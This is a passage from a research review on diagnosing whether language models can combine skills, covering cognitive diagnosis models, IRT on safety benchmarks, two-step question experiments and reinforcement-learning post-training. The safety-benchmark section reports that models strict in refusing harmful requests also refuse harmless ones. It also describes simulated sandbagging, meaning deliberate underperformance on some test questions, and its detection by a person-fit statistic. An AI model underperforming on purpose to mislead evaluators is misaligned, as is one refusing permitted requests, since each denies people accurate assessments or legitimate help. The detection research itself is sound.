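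Arda and colleagues found that the profiles added almost no information to subtask scores. They checked whether a language model's estimated ability on a skill predicted its accuracy on new questions requiring that skill. After they controlled for overall accuracy, the correlation was 0.35, though shuffling the skill labels still gave 0.22. The correlation fell to 0.135 when they controlled for accuracy on each benchmark, and to 0.021 when they controlled for accuracy on each of the benchmarks' 38 subtasks.

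The profiles still have practical uses. Choosing a language model for each question by predicted success gave 65.7% correct answers, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest one. SkillEval can also estimate a new language model's benchmark scores from 20 well-chosen questions about as accurately as from 100 random ones. But it transfers poorly to unfamiliar material. When Arda and colleagues trained it without MuSR and IFEval and tested it on both, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Inferring hazardous skills from ordinary benchmarks would require a similar transfer.

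SkillEval is poorly suited to finding composition failure, partly because of how its questions are labelled. Clustering reduced the average number of skills per question from 2.9 to 1.5, so at most about half of the questions can be labelled with more than one. If two of a question's skills fall into the same cluster, the Q-matrix no longer records that the question combines them. Some labels may have included the combining step even before clustering. For example, the labelling instructions include the skill "integrating alibis and motives to identify suspects", which covers finding the alibis, finding the motives and putting them together.

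The second reason is that θ is the only term in the formula specific to the language model. As in DINA, two language models with the same profile therefore get the same prediction on any question. If one of them combines skills badly, the system can lower that model's estimated abilities or leave the failures as prediction error, but it cannot record the cause.

The results can be ambiguous, as they are for one BBH question about a series of book trades. According to the Q-matrix, the question requires following a sequence of events and keeping track of who holds which book. Language models with both skills answered correctly 74% of the time, those with only one skill 33% or 22% of the time, depending on the skill, and those with neither 10% of the time. The failures of language models with both skills could include composition failures, but they could also be ordinary unreliability. In a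 separate analysis, Arda and colleagues count a skill as mastered if the expected success rate on its questions is above 50%. By that standard, a language model that succeeds 60% of the time on each of two skills has mastered both, yet its independence baseline for a question requiring both is only 36%.

### Levels of ability and mastery profiles

SkillEval estimates a level of ability on each skill, whereas DINA classifies the test taker only as having the skill or not. An analyst using levels must therefore choose a cut-off for passing a part "reliably". Levels can also hide the contrast between the parts and the whole in a composition failure. The test taker with scores of 9, 9 and 1 fitted none of DINA's profiles, but a diagnostic model with levels can partly fit those scores by assigning middling ability on both skills.

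Two other studies that call their work cognitive diagnosis also estimate levels. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and tested 41 language models on three benchmarks. An AI labelled the questions, and experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked 10% of the labels. Twenty-two of the abilities are areas of knowledge, such as polynomials or probability. The other 13 are ways of using that knowledge, such as "synthesis and evaluation", "procedure construction" (designing a method for a new problem) and "procedure execution" (carrying out a method).

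Of these studies, this one comes closest to giving composition its own column. A language model with high scores for knowledge and execution but a low score for procedure construction would look like one that has the component skills but can't combine them. But no question can test procedure construction alone, and a "combining" column has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues validated each ability by comparing its estimates with accuracy on the questions carrying its label. For 18 of the 35 abilities, the correlation was above 0.7 on at least two benchmarks. This shows that the estimates follow performance on those questions, but they would do so even if the label named the wrong ability.

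The framework predicted answers to unseen questions with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each language model, so a method can score well just by predicting which questions are hard for all of them. This effect was large in SkillEval, where the average profile achieved an AUC of 0.68 with no answers from a new language model and only 0.69 with 7,618 answers. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a method captures differences between language models.

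The financial framework, FinCDM, starts from the Chinese accountancy examination. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts write 210 questions, three on each of 70 concepts such as leases and long-term investment decisions. They sampled ten answers to each question from each of 30 language models. Their method splits the table of answers into two smaller tables, one describing what each question demands and the other what each model can do. Multiplying these tables gives the predicted scores. Each prediction adds up contributions from different abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, unlike in the MLTM.

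Kuang and colleagues counted a concept as mastered if its estimated score was above 0.9. GLM4 mastered the most, 40 of the 70, although it answered only 63% of the questions correctly. One version of Doubao answered 84% correctly but mastered 34. Some of the gaps in the profiles are real. Claude 3.5, for example, was marked as lacking two concepts, and it had answered all six questions on them incorrectly. But three questions per concept are too few to establish that a language model has the concept reliably. The experts wrote each question to test a particular concept, and the test has no set of questions combining concepts on which a composition failure could appear.

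### Diagnosing mastery in mathematics and medicine

Liu and colleagues fitted DINA to language models' answers to MATH Level 5, the benchmark's hardest section. They removed questions and language models with less than 5% correct answers, which left 903 questions and 2,765 language models. They then used a program to sort the questions into 28 clusters by the meaning of their text and solutions, and treated each cluster as a skill. Each question therefore started with one skill, but the fitting procedure could add or remove skills to fit the answers better.

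Some of the added skills make sense. For example, a question about finding the shortest distance from a point to a curve was first labelled with the range of functions and gained "solve equations". But a question about adding up the odd numbers between 500 and 700 gained "game theory with integers", which the paper's notes call noise. Revising the Q-matrix this way could also hide a composition failure. If language models have a question's listed skills but keep failing it, the procedure can improve the fit by adding another skill that they seem to lack.

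The average guess value was 0.15. The paper gives an average "slipping" value of 0.53, but its notation does not make clear whether this is the chance of failing or of succeeding with all the required skills. Either way, language models that supposedly had every skill a question needed failed about half the time. Composition failures could explain some of this, but the slipping value does not distinguish them from missing skills or calculation errors.

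Average mastery ranked language models much as plain accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the profiles differed somewhat in shape. The Qwen family was fairly even across the 28 skills, while DeepSeek's average mastery ranged from 0.58 for common divisors and multiples to 0.20 for vector operations. Individual profiles are less certain. In simulations with 30 skills, 1,000 questions, and slip and guess both at 0.3, the procedure got 98% of individual skills right but the complete profile right for only about 61% of test takers. Half of the simulated questions tested a single skill, which should have made the diagnosis easier.

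Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, use composition failure to explain the value of diagnosis. They describe a student who correctly answers one question on reading heart traces and one on drug treatment, then fails a question that needs both. They write that diagnosis would show that this student has both skills but "struggles with integration".

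Their method doesn't support that conclusion. It compares a student's answers with the ideal answers for each profile and picks the closest profile. In the simplest version of the method, the student's answers (right, right, wrong) are equally close to the ideal answers for "both skills", "only heart traces" and "only drug treatment", which is the same three-way tie that DINA produced. The version Zheng and colleagues used adjusts the ideal answers to fit the data, but it still has no profile for a student who can't integrate the skills.

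They applied it to 41 language models and 2,809 private examination questions covering 22 medical fields. Every model mastered 15 of the fields and none mastered two others, so only five fields distinguished between them. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with a comparatively low total score, mastered at least 17. With so little variation, the profiles are little help in explaining why one model fails a question that another passes. The skills are also medical specialities, so a question labelled with only one may still require several steps of reasoning.

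### Predicting whole tasks from separate tests

All of these studies infer skills from a single set of examination-style questions. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) instead tested knowledge and reasoning separately and used the results to predict AI agents' success on full scientific tasks. They wrote diagnostic questions for eight scientific domains and used IRT to estimate each language model's knowledge and reasoning in each one. They also ran the same models as agents more than 25,000 times in total on these tasks, which included simulating molecules and working out which ions a sample contains.

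Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation explained by the study's prediction model, and the domain and scope of the task accounted for 30.1%. The software that manages the language model's prompts and tools accounted for only 1.5%. But the study used three language models, so each domain has only three values for reasoning ability. The effect of any other property that ranked the three models in the same order would look like an effect of reasoning.

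This design scores component skills and whole tasks separately. Ríos-García and colleagues used these scores to explain success rates, but did not count how often an agent failed a task after showing the abilities it needed. Their records of the agents' work are a more direct sign of trouble connecting steps. In 68% of runs, according to labels assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent gathered evidence and then carried on without using it.

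Planning might also be measurable separately. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) applies IRT to right-or-wrong answers on planning problems and reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities. Composition includes choosing and ordering steps, so a single "combining" column may be too coarse.

### Safety benchmarks

In AI safety, researchers have applied psychometric models to tests of how language models behave. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted IRT models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable questions. Most of these benchmarks count a refusal to help with a harmful request as correct. One counts answering a harmless request that looks harmful as correct, and another rewards truthful answers.

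Three factors explained 77% of the variation in ability across the benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. A single factor explained only 47%, so one overall safety score would miss much of the variation. Language models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones.

These scores measure safety behaviour, not hazardous skill. A language model can refuse a request it could carry out, or agree to one it would get wrong. The study could not have detected composition failure on a hazardous task because it never tested whether any language model could complete one.

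One of its methods, the person-fit statistic, is still relevant. It measures how surprising a test taker's pattern of answers is, given their overall ability. For example, failing easy questions while passing hard ones is unusual even if the total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed language models to be extra cautious on only some test questions, as a simple form of sandbagging. The statistic detected at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary language models.

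A language model that passes single-skill questions but fails joint questions of similar difficulty would also have a surprising pattern of answers. The statistic would not show whether the cause was poor composition, sandbagging or a missing skill. If most language models fail the joint questions, the pattern will no longer look surprising.

### The missing study of hazardous skills

No published CDM appears to have been fitted to results from dangerous-capability evaluations. SkillEval's five benchmarks include no tests of tool use or safety. The nearest work in cybersecurity is *CWE-bench* (2026), which fits a one-ability IRT model to the results of eleven AI agents on 250 defensive security tasks. It estimates that even the strongest agent has at most a 50% chance of solving each of 66 tasks. Because every agent attempted every task, the fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order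 as their success rates. The IRT model includes only one ability, so it can't show which skills, if any, an agent lacks on those 66 tasks.

A shortage of test takers is one obstacle to a diagnostic version. Few language models are at the frontier at any time, and eleven agents are far too few to fit a diagnostic model with many skills. Even with nearly 200 language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that standard IRT estimates were unstable. They split their sample in half and fitted the IRT model to each half's results on one benchmark. The 25 questions that best separated strong from weak language models in the first half kept only 28% of that power in the second. Adding assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. An analyst could add thousands of older and weaker language models, as SkillEval does, but the skills that separate those models may not be the ones that matter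 at the frontier.

Evaluators also have good reasons to keep hazardous questions private, and often the answers too. SkillEval and the study by Liu and colleagues were possible because public datasets list each language model's result on each question. An outside analyst can't fit a CDM from a developer's overall scores alone, and can't check the Q-matrix without seeing the questions.

Suitable tasks are also scarce. Few of the public benchmarks studied so far include both tasks that combine several skills and repeated tests of each skill those tasks require, and end-to-end evaluations of hazardous tasks are expensive to run even once.

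The last obstacle is that language models' skills are strongly correlated. Arda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a single factor explained 79% of the variation across six benchmarks. In their own data, 52 of the 55 language models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. When almost every language model with one skill also has another, the answers contain little information about what each skill contributes alone. The theorem that Liu and colleagues cite to justify their estimates assumes that every possible profile occurs among the test takers. Their 28 skills allow about 268 million profiles, far more than their 2,765 language models could cover.

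## Controlled experiments on composition

An analyst who fits a CDM to a leaderboard is limited to the benchmark's questions. An experimenter can instead write one question that needs two steps and a separate question for each step, then give all three to the same model. Embretson's early studies of verbal analogies used much the same design with people. Researchers now use it to look for composition failure in language models, on harmless material such as historical dates, shopping and toy blocks.

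### Two-step questions

Press and colleagues applied this design to language models in 2022. They tested the GPT-3 family on questions that need two pieces of knowledge, such as when the person who gave the "I have a dream" speech died. The models failed some of these questions even though they could answer both parts. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

Those models are long out of date. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and 18 kinds of task. One task gives a book's title and asks for the year its author was born. Another gives a word and asks for the Spanish for its opposite. The prompt showed ten solved examples with no reasoning between question and answer. Among the questions where a model gets every step right, the gap is the share where it still gets the whole question wrong. For a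 Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks.

Larger models had smaller gaps. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), with nearly all of the improvement coming below 70 billion. Models that reason in writing before they answer also had smaller gaps, with 18% for o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. o4-mini and GPT-4o may differ in other ways, so written reasoning may not explain all of the difference between them.

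Khandelwal and Pavlick also examined how models reached correct answers, by decoding the 3-billion-parameter model's internal state layer by layer. When the model translated the opposite of a given word, that opposite usually appeared partway through the layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. A model can therefore answer a two-step question without visibly taking both steps, much as the agents in Højmark and colleagues' tests reached correct answers by unlisted routes.

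### Common sense and arithmetic

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that each require a common-sense choice followed by a single arithmetic operation. In one, a garage contains a power drill, hammers, extension cords, a leaf blower and screwdrivers, and the model must say how many items belong in a weatherproof cabinet for electrical goods. The common-sense part is to identify the items that go in the cabinet, and the arithmetic part is to say how many there are, given their names.

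The team tested 61 models on 180 of these questions, letting them reason in writing, and reported detailed results for 16. On average, those 16 answered both parts correctly for 80% of the questions but the whole question correctly for only 51%, a gap of 29 percentage points. The gap ranged from about 17 points for the best 70-billion-parameter models to 38 points for one 8-billion-parameter model.

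Forty-five people without special expertise answered the same questions. They got both parts right 79% of the time and the whole right 83% of the time. These figures show that the whole questions were not unusually hard or ambiguous, but not whether any individual could combine the parts, because different people answered the parts and the whole of each question.

AgentCoMa's 29-point gap is the difference between two overall rates, whereas the measure that Khandelwal and Pavlick take from Press and colleagues counts the individual questions where a model gets both parts right but the whole wrong. Alazraki and colleagues report that about three quarters of the failures on whole questions were of this kind. Since the models failed 49% of whole questions on average, the composition gap by this measure is roughly 36% of all questions, or 45% of those where both parts were right. The 29 points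 are closer to a shortfall from the independence baseline, which here would be 79%.

The same models showed almost no gap on two older benchmarks. The gap was under 1 point on MultiArith, a set of two-step arithmetic problems. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions from Press and colleagues, the models got both parts right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52% of the time, and most failures came from not knowing one of the facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick found large gaps on factual questions, but most of their models had to answer at once, while the models tested here could write out the intermediate fact.

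Alazraki and colleagues attribute the gap on their benchmark to the mixture of common sense and arithmetic, which appears to be rare in training data. In two of the models, they traced which internal units influenced the answers. The units involved in whole questions overlapped substantially with those for the arithmetic parts (39% and 54%) but little with those for the common-sense parts (3% and 10%). The models therefore seem to have treated the questions as plain arithmetic.

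The wording of the parts may have hidden some of the difficulty. One question gives the sizes of a tiled kitchen and a carpeted bedroom and asks how many square metres of floor "you" mop. Its common-sense part asks which of the floors can be mopped, a step that the whole question leaves unstated. Recognising that this step is needed counts as composition, but an evaluator could also call it a third skill that neither part tests.

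Extra detail in the whole questions also explains some of the gap. When Alazraki and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to the common-sense parts, average accuracy on those parts fell from 88% to 81%. That drop would lower the independence baseline to about 73%, so distraction might account for about 7 of the 29 points. Prompting the models to pose and answer their own sub-questions barely helped, leaving a gap of 27 points.

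Models can also fail to recognise which skills a task needs even when the prompt demonstrates them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models by giving them examples of two operations, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with a few examples of both together. Adding more examples of the single operations generally lowered accuracy on the combined task. The models often treated the new problem as a case of one operation and performed only that one. Many of these models date from 2023, but the experiment shows that demonstrating the component skills does not necessarily help a model combine them.

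### Checking that the knowledge is stable

A model that answers a sub-question correctly once may fail it under another wording, and the whole question words it differently. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to remove this source of error with two checks. From 79 historical facts, such as the year the telephone was invented, they built 390 questions that each combine 2 to 11 of them. A model passed the knowledge check for a question if it correctly gave every fact the question needed under each of several wordings. It passed the sub-question check if it correctly answered each part of the question when asked separately. The composition failure rate is the share of questions the model still gets wrong among those for which it passed both checks.

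The knowledge check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that passed the sub-question check, according to the main text, or 14% to 48%, according to the appendix. Including the removed questions would have raised the models' overall failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unstable knowledge therefore inflates the measured failure rate but accounts for only a small part of it.

Three models had nearly the same stable knowledge, between 88% and 90%, but different post-training. Qwen3-8B learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct final answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from human ratings of its answers, and DeepHermes-3-8B learned to imitate worked reasoning. On two-step questions, which ask which of two events came first, Qwen3-8B failed 0% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 12%, and DeepHermes-3-8B 47%. Random guessing would fail half the time, so DeepHermes did about as well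 as guessing on questions where it knew the dates.

The samples are very small. The percentages stand for 0 of 17 questions, 3 of 25 and 9 of 19. If Qwen3 and DeepHermes were equally good, a split as uneven as theirs would arise about once in a thousand tries. The difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues ran three further sets of questions, and the size of the differences changed greatly:

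| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepHermes-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two distant events came first | 0% of 17 | 12% of 25 | 47% of 19 |
| 360 short questions on widely known facts | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Mixed science and history | 21% of 100 | 27% of 98 | 24% of 88 |
| Overlapping periods and several conditions | 3% | 50% | 40% |

Qwen3 did best every time, but its lead over DeepHermes ranged from 3 to 47 points, and the order of DeepHermes and Qwen2.5 varied. The 47-point lead is the most striking result in the paper, but also one of the least reliable.

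Qwen2.5 failed more often on questions that needed more facts, with failure rates of 70% for four facts, 79% for six and 81% for eight. The kind of question also mattered. With four facts, Qwen3 failed 5 of 13 questions about which events came after a given one, but 13 of 14 questions that required putting all four in order.

### Errors in the scoring

These rates are all upper bounds because another language model judged the answers too strictly. When a person rechecked 225 of its decisions, the judge had accepted only 57% of the answers that the person considered correct. Yu and colleagues had chosen many hard cases for this sample, so the judge's error rate across all answers is probably lower.

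Some of the reference answers are also wrong or too narrow. In one published example of a composition failure, the question was what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model correctly answered Yuri Gagarin's flight (1961), but the scoring accepted only the Cuban Missile Crisis. In another example, the question was which event happened between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and the reference answer was the French Revolution.

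A further check supplied every fact in the prompt, which was meant to rule out faulty recall as the cause of the failures, but its figures are inconsistent. Qwen2.5 reportedly answered 97% of 33 whole questions correctly in one group, which implies one failure, yet the paper reports 11 failures among 12 of those questions. Faulty recall therefore remains a possible cause.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) also had scoring errors. It examined groups of related mathematics problems and at first found a composition gap in 33% to 48% of groups, depending on the model. This fell to 24% to 37% after the researchers removed cases that a stronger model flagged as grading errors. They then retested 18 groups that they had already judged by hand to be genuine composition failures, and found faulty reference answers in five. A question that combines several steps gives its writer more chances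 to make a mistake, so faulty answer keys can look like composition failures.

### Training and written reasoning

Qwen3 and DeepHermes differ in more than their post-training, so Yu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same two-fact and four-fact questions, using a different method for each. The first copy learned to reproduce the correct answer. The second learned to reproduce a written chain of reasoning followed by the answer. The third learned through reinforcement learning, mainly from rewards for correct final answers.

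Before training, the model failed 70% of the four-fact questions that passed both checks. The copy trained on answers failed 64%, the copy trained on reasoning failed 77%, and the copy trained with reinforcement learning failed 24.5%. Stable knowledge changed by only a few points, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed how the model used facts it already knew. Imitating good reasoning did not help and may have hurt performance.

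These figures may overstate what the model learned. The study's reinforcement runs used training sets of 120, 210 or 300 questions, exactly the numbers the benchmark contains at the main lengths each run covered. Yu and colleagues may therefore have tested the models largely on their training questions, where memorized answers would look like better composition.

Results on longer questions avoid this problem, although they draw on the same 79 facts. Training on questions with two and four facts reduced the failure rate on six-fact questions from 79% to 60%, and on eight-fact questions from 81% to 74%. After a longer run that included six-fact questions, the eight-fact rate was still 72%. It fell to 36% only when training included eight-fact questions. The evidence for a general improvement in composition is thus positive but much weaker than the drop from 70% to 24.5% suggests.

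Many failures disappeared without any training when the model could reason at greater length. The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning. Yu and colleagues turned on Qwen3's thinking mode, which let it write up to about 16,000 tokens before answering. Qwen3 then corrected 13 of 18 failures on four-fact questions, 7 of 10 on six-fact questions and 3 of 4 on eight-fact questions, or 72% in all. Asking Qwen2.5 to work step by step also reduced its failure rate, from around 70–75% to 43%, but made no difference on two-fact questions.

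A model's composition failure rate also depends on the prompt. On 122 questions whose facts Qwen2.5 knew, it declined to answer 3% of the time when the prompt asked for brief reasoning and 46% of the time with a plain-text prompt that asked for no reasoning. It gave the same answer under all three prompts the study compared on only 24 of the questions.

Written reasoning does not always help. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested models that take spoken input. The models had to find the right segment of a recording, recover the question in it and answer it. A prompt that listed these steps in order improved all four models on factual questions, by 2 to 15 points. On mathematics questions, it helped two models and hurt the other two.

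### One call or two

An evaluator can also connect the skills for the model, by running it once for each skill and passing the result to the next run. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) compared this with asking for both skills in a single run. The skills were artificial. Each was a block of 20 learned input vectors that, when placed before the input, made an otherwise unchanged model carry out one operation. One block moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped the digits in each neighbouring pair, turning that result into 66747328. Other blocks edited a name or a total in a record.

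None of the seven models tested averaged above 7.6% accuracy with both blocks in one call, but all averaged between 88.2% and 100% with two calls. The experimenters supplied the right skills in the right order, so the models failed at connecting the skills rather than at choosing or ordering them. However, using two calls also gave the models more computation and a clean intermediate answer, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

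Part of the failure came from the layout of the prompt. Most of the digit skills stopped working when the researchers put an empty gap between the block and the number, even with no other skill present. Retraining the skills to tolerate extra material largely fixed this on the smallest model but did not fix composition. Every skill then scored 100% alone, but the typical pair scored 0.3%.

The skills did combine well with the partner blocks they were trained next to, with median accuracy across pairs of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on the other. The researchers then replaced each partner with a separately trained block for the same operation, which scored at least 90% alone. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Two blocks could therefore pass the same component test and still behave very differently in combination.

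Repairing one combination of skills did little to improve others. On the smallest model, further training raised average accuracy to 90.4% on the pairs it covered, but accuracy was only 10.4% when the repaired skill followed a skill it had not been paired with in that training.

The failure was probably so severe partly because the skills were supplied as learned blocks. When the researchers replaced the blocks with written instructions and examples, the 7-billion-parameter model came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs. Most AI agents today receive skills as text or code. They also work over many calls, so the software around an agent may already supply connections that the model can't make in a single call. A single-call test could therefore underestimate what the model does in use.

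### Ability that goes unused

A model might also know how to combine its skills but put less effort into each skill when it is part of a larger task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated toy blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 readings would reduce that error to about 0.2 cm.

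The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks it believed to be tallest. This gives a baseline for the whole task, as multiplying success rates does, but it can also handle results that are better or worse instead of right or wrong. They defined goal-directedness as

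(actual result − random result) / (simulated result − random result)

A score of 0 means the model did no better than an agent choosing at random. A score of 1 means it did as well as its ability on the parts allows, so a model with poor measuring skills can still score 1.

Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower. Everitt and colleagues found that prompt length did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its measuring ability predicted.

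This explanation depends on the model understanding how the parts fit together, since otherwise poor planning would produce the same score. The run records suggest that the models nearly always understood this. However, in three of the four tasks, some models needed a prompt to realise that their first idea might not be the best, so they did not do all of the planning themselves.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy when models had to solve several problems in one response, even though the model had solved each problem in all three separate attempts. The drop appeared on most datasets, and neither prompt length nor unreadable answers explained it. The datasets that showed no drop needed little reasoning, which fits the idea that models put less effort into each problem when there are more of them. Some of the drop could be ordinary unreliability,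 because a model that solves a problem 80% of the time will pass three attempts in a row about half the time.

When a model has an ability but doesn't use it, a stronger prompt or a larger token allowance may bring it out immediately. Yu and colleagues' results with written reasoning suggest that many apparent composition failures are cases of this.

### What a skill profile leaves out

These experiments score each model on both the parts and the whole of the same question, so they directly record the case that DINA could not represent. They can also be used to estimate Embretson's *a*, the probability of passing the whole after passing every part, separately for each model. On the two-step history questions, the estimates from Yu and colleagues' results are 1.00 for Qwen3, 0.88 for Qwen2.5 and 0.53 for DeepHermes. The three models would look almost identical in a skill profile that listed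 only knowledge of dates.

An experimenter can also change one condition and see whether the failure goes away. Letting the model write more, splitting the task into two calls, and asking for more effort each test a different explanation for the failure. Fitting a CDM to a fixed table of answers can't test explanations this way, however many models the table contains.

### From small models to the frontier

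The models in *Composition Collapse* had 7 to 13 billion parameters, and those in *When Skills Fail to Compose* had at most 7 billion. Composition may improve late and suddenly as models grow, so results from small models may not predict how large ones perform. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports models that recalled a person's birth year at least 99% of the time. Most were close to guessing when the question identified that person through someone else and they had to answer immediately. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, got about half of these questions right.

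Far larger models do better on questions of this type. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested commercial models on questions such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. An evaluator extrapolating from small models would have expected it to answer almost none correctly. But progress was uneven. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on two-step questions, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

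Alazraki and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google, some on only 60 questions. Accuracy on the whole questions ranged from 13 points above the independence baseline to 30 points below it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model will show a gap of 29 points.

Researchers use invented facts and operations so that a model can't have memorised the combined answer, but tests that use only new material may exaggerate how badly a model combines what it learned in its original training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models which failed to combine two invented facts could succeed when one was real. The digit skills likewise worked with familiar partners but failed with new ones.

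Toy tasks can also make composition look easier than it is. Most of these experiments used between 2 and 11 steps, chosen in advance by the researchers, with a known answer at the end. A longer task may require the model to work out the steps itself and notice when one has gone wrong. But an agent working on a real task can often use tools, check its work and try again, which most of these experiments did not allow. The measured gaps could therefore be larger or smaller than those of a frontier agent.

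## Experiments on post-training

Developers often train a model further after an evaluator has found a composition failure in it. Yu and colleagues' comparison of training methods suggested that reinforcement learning can reduce these failures without adding much knowledge. Researchers disagree about how. Training may teach the model to combine its skills in new ways, or the model may already combine them correctly once in a hundred or a thousand attempts, and training may make those rare successes common. If the model already succeeds occasionally, an evaluator could detect the ability before further training by giving the model enough attempts, but an ability that training creates might appear without warning.

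### Making rare successes common

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts each training problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

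Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same happens if all eight are right. A model that never solves a problem can therefore improve on it only by learning from other problems.

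Reinforcement learning seems well suited to making rare successes common, and there is strong evidence that it often does this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models (those before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

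For example, suppose a model solves each of a test's two problems on 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 45%. But its pass@256, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, has fallen from 99% to 50%, because it can now solve only one of the two problems.

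With many attempts, a model may also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Longer training did not reverse the pattern either. As one training run continued, success on a single attempt rose from 26% to 43% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell.

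By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the limit seems to come from training a model only on its own successes.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks designed to test composition. In one task, the model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a list of actions, and the test requires longer lists than those in training. With one attempt, a Llama model succeeded 11% of the time after supervised training and 19% after further reinforcement learning. With ten attempts, both versions succeeded 24% of the time.

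Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change it. Their choice of benchmarks may also have affected the result. If a base model can already solve most of the problems within a few hundred attempts, few are left for testing whether training adds anything.

### Learning to combine known functions

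Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise that objection in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, and they designed an experiment to avoid it. They taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 functions that transform a string of letters, such as by removing the vowels or reversing the order. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model could not work out from the name what the function did. The model first learned single functions by imitating correct solutions. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that included the functions' names but not their definitions, and it was rewarded only for correct final answers. A two-function problem might require the model to remove the vowels from "planet" and reverse the result, giving "tnlp".

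Reinforcement learning on single-function problems raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two-function problems and near zero on longer ones. Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on longer ones too, from 5% to around 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four. The test problems combined functions that the model had not practised combining, so it could not have memorised the answers.

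Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems did not have this effect. It reached 15% on new two-function problems and never more than 2.6% on three-function problems, compared with 64% and 27% for the reinforcement-trained model.

On problems with one or two functions, the model without reinforcement learning caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on the hard problems, which had five functions, the lead of the model with reinforcement learning grew from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024.

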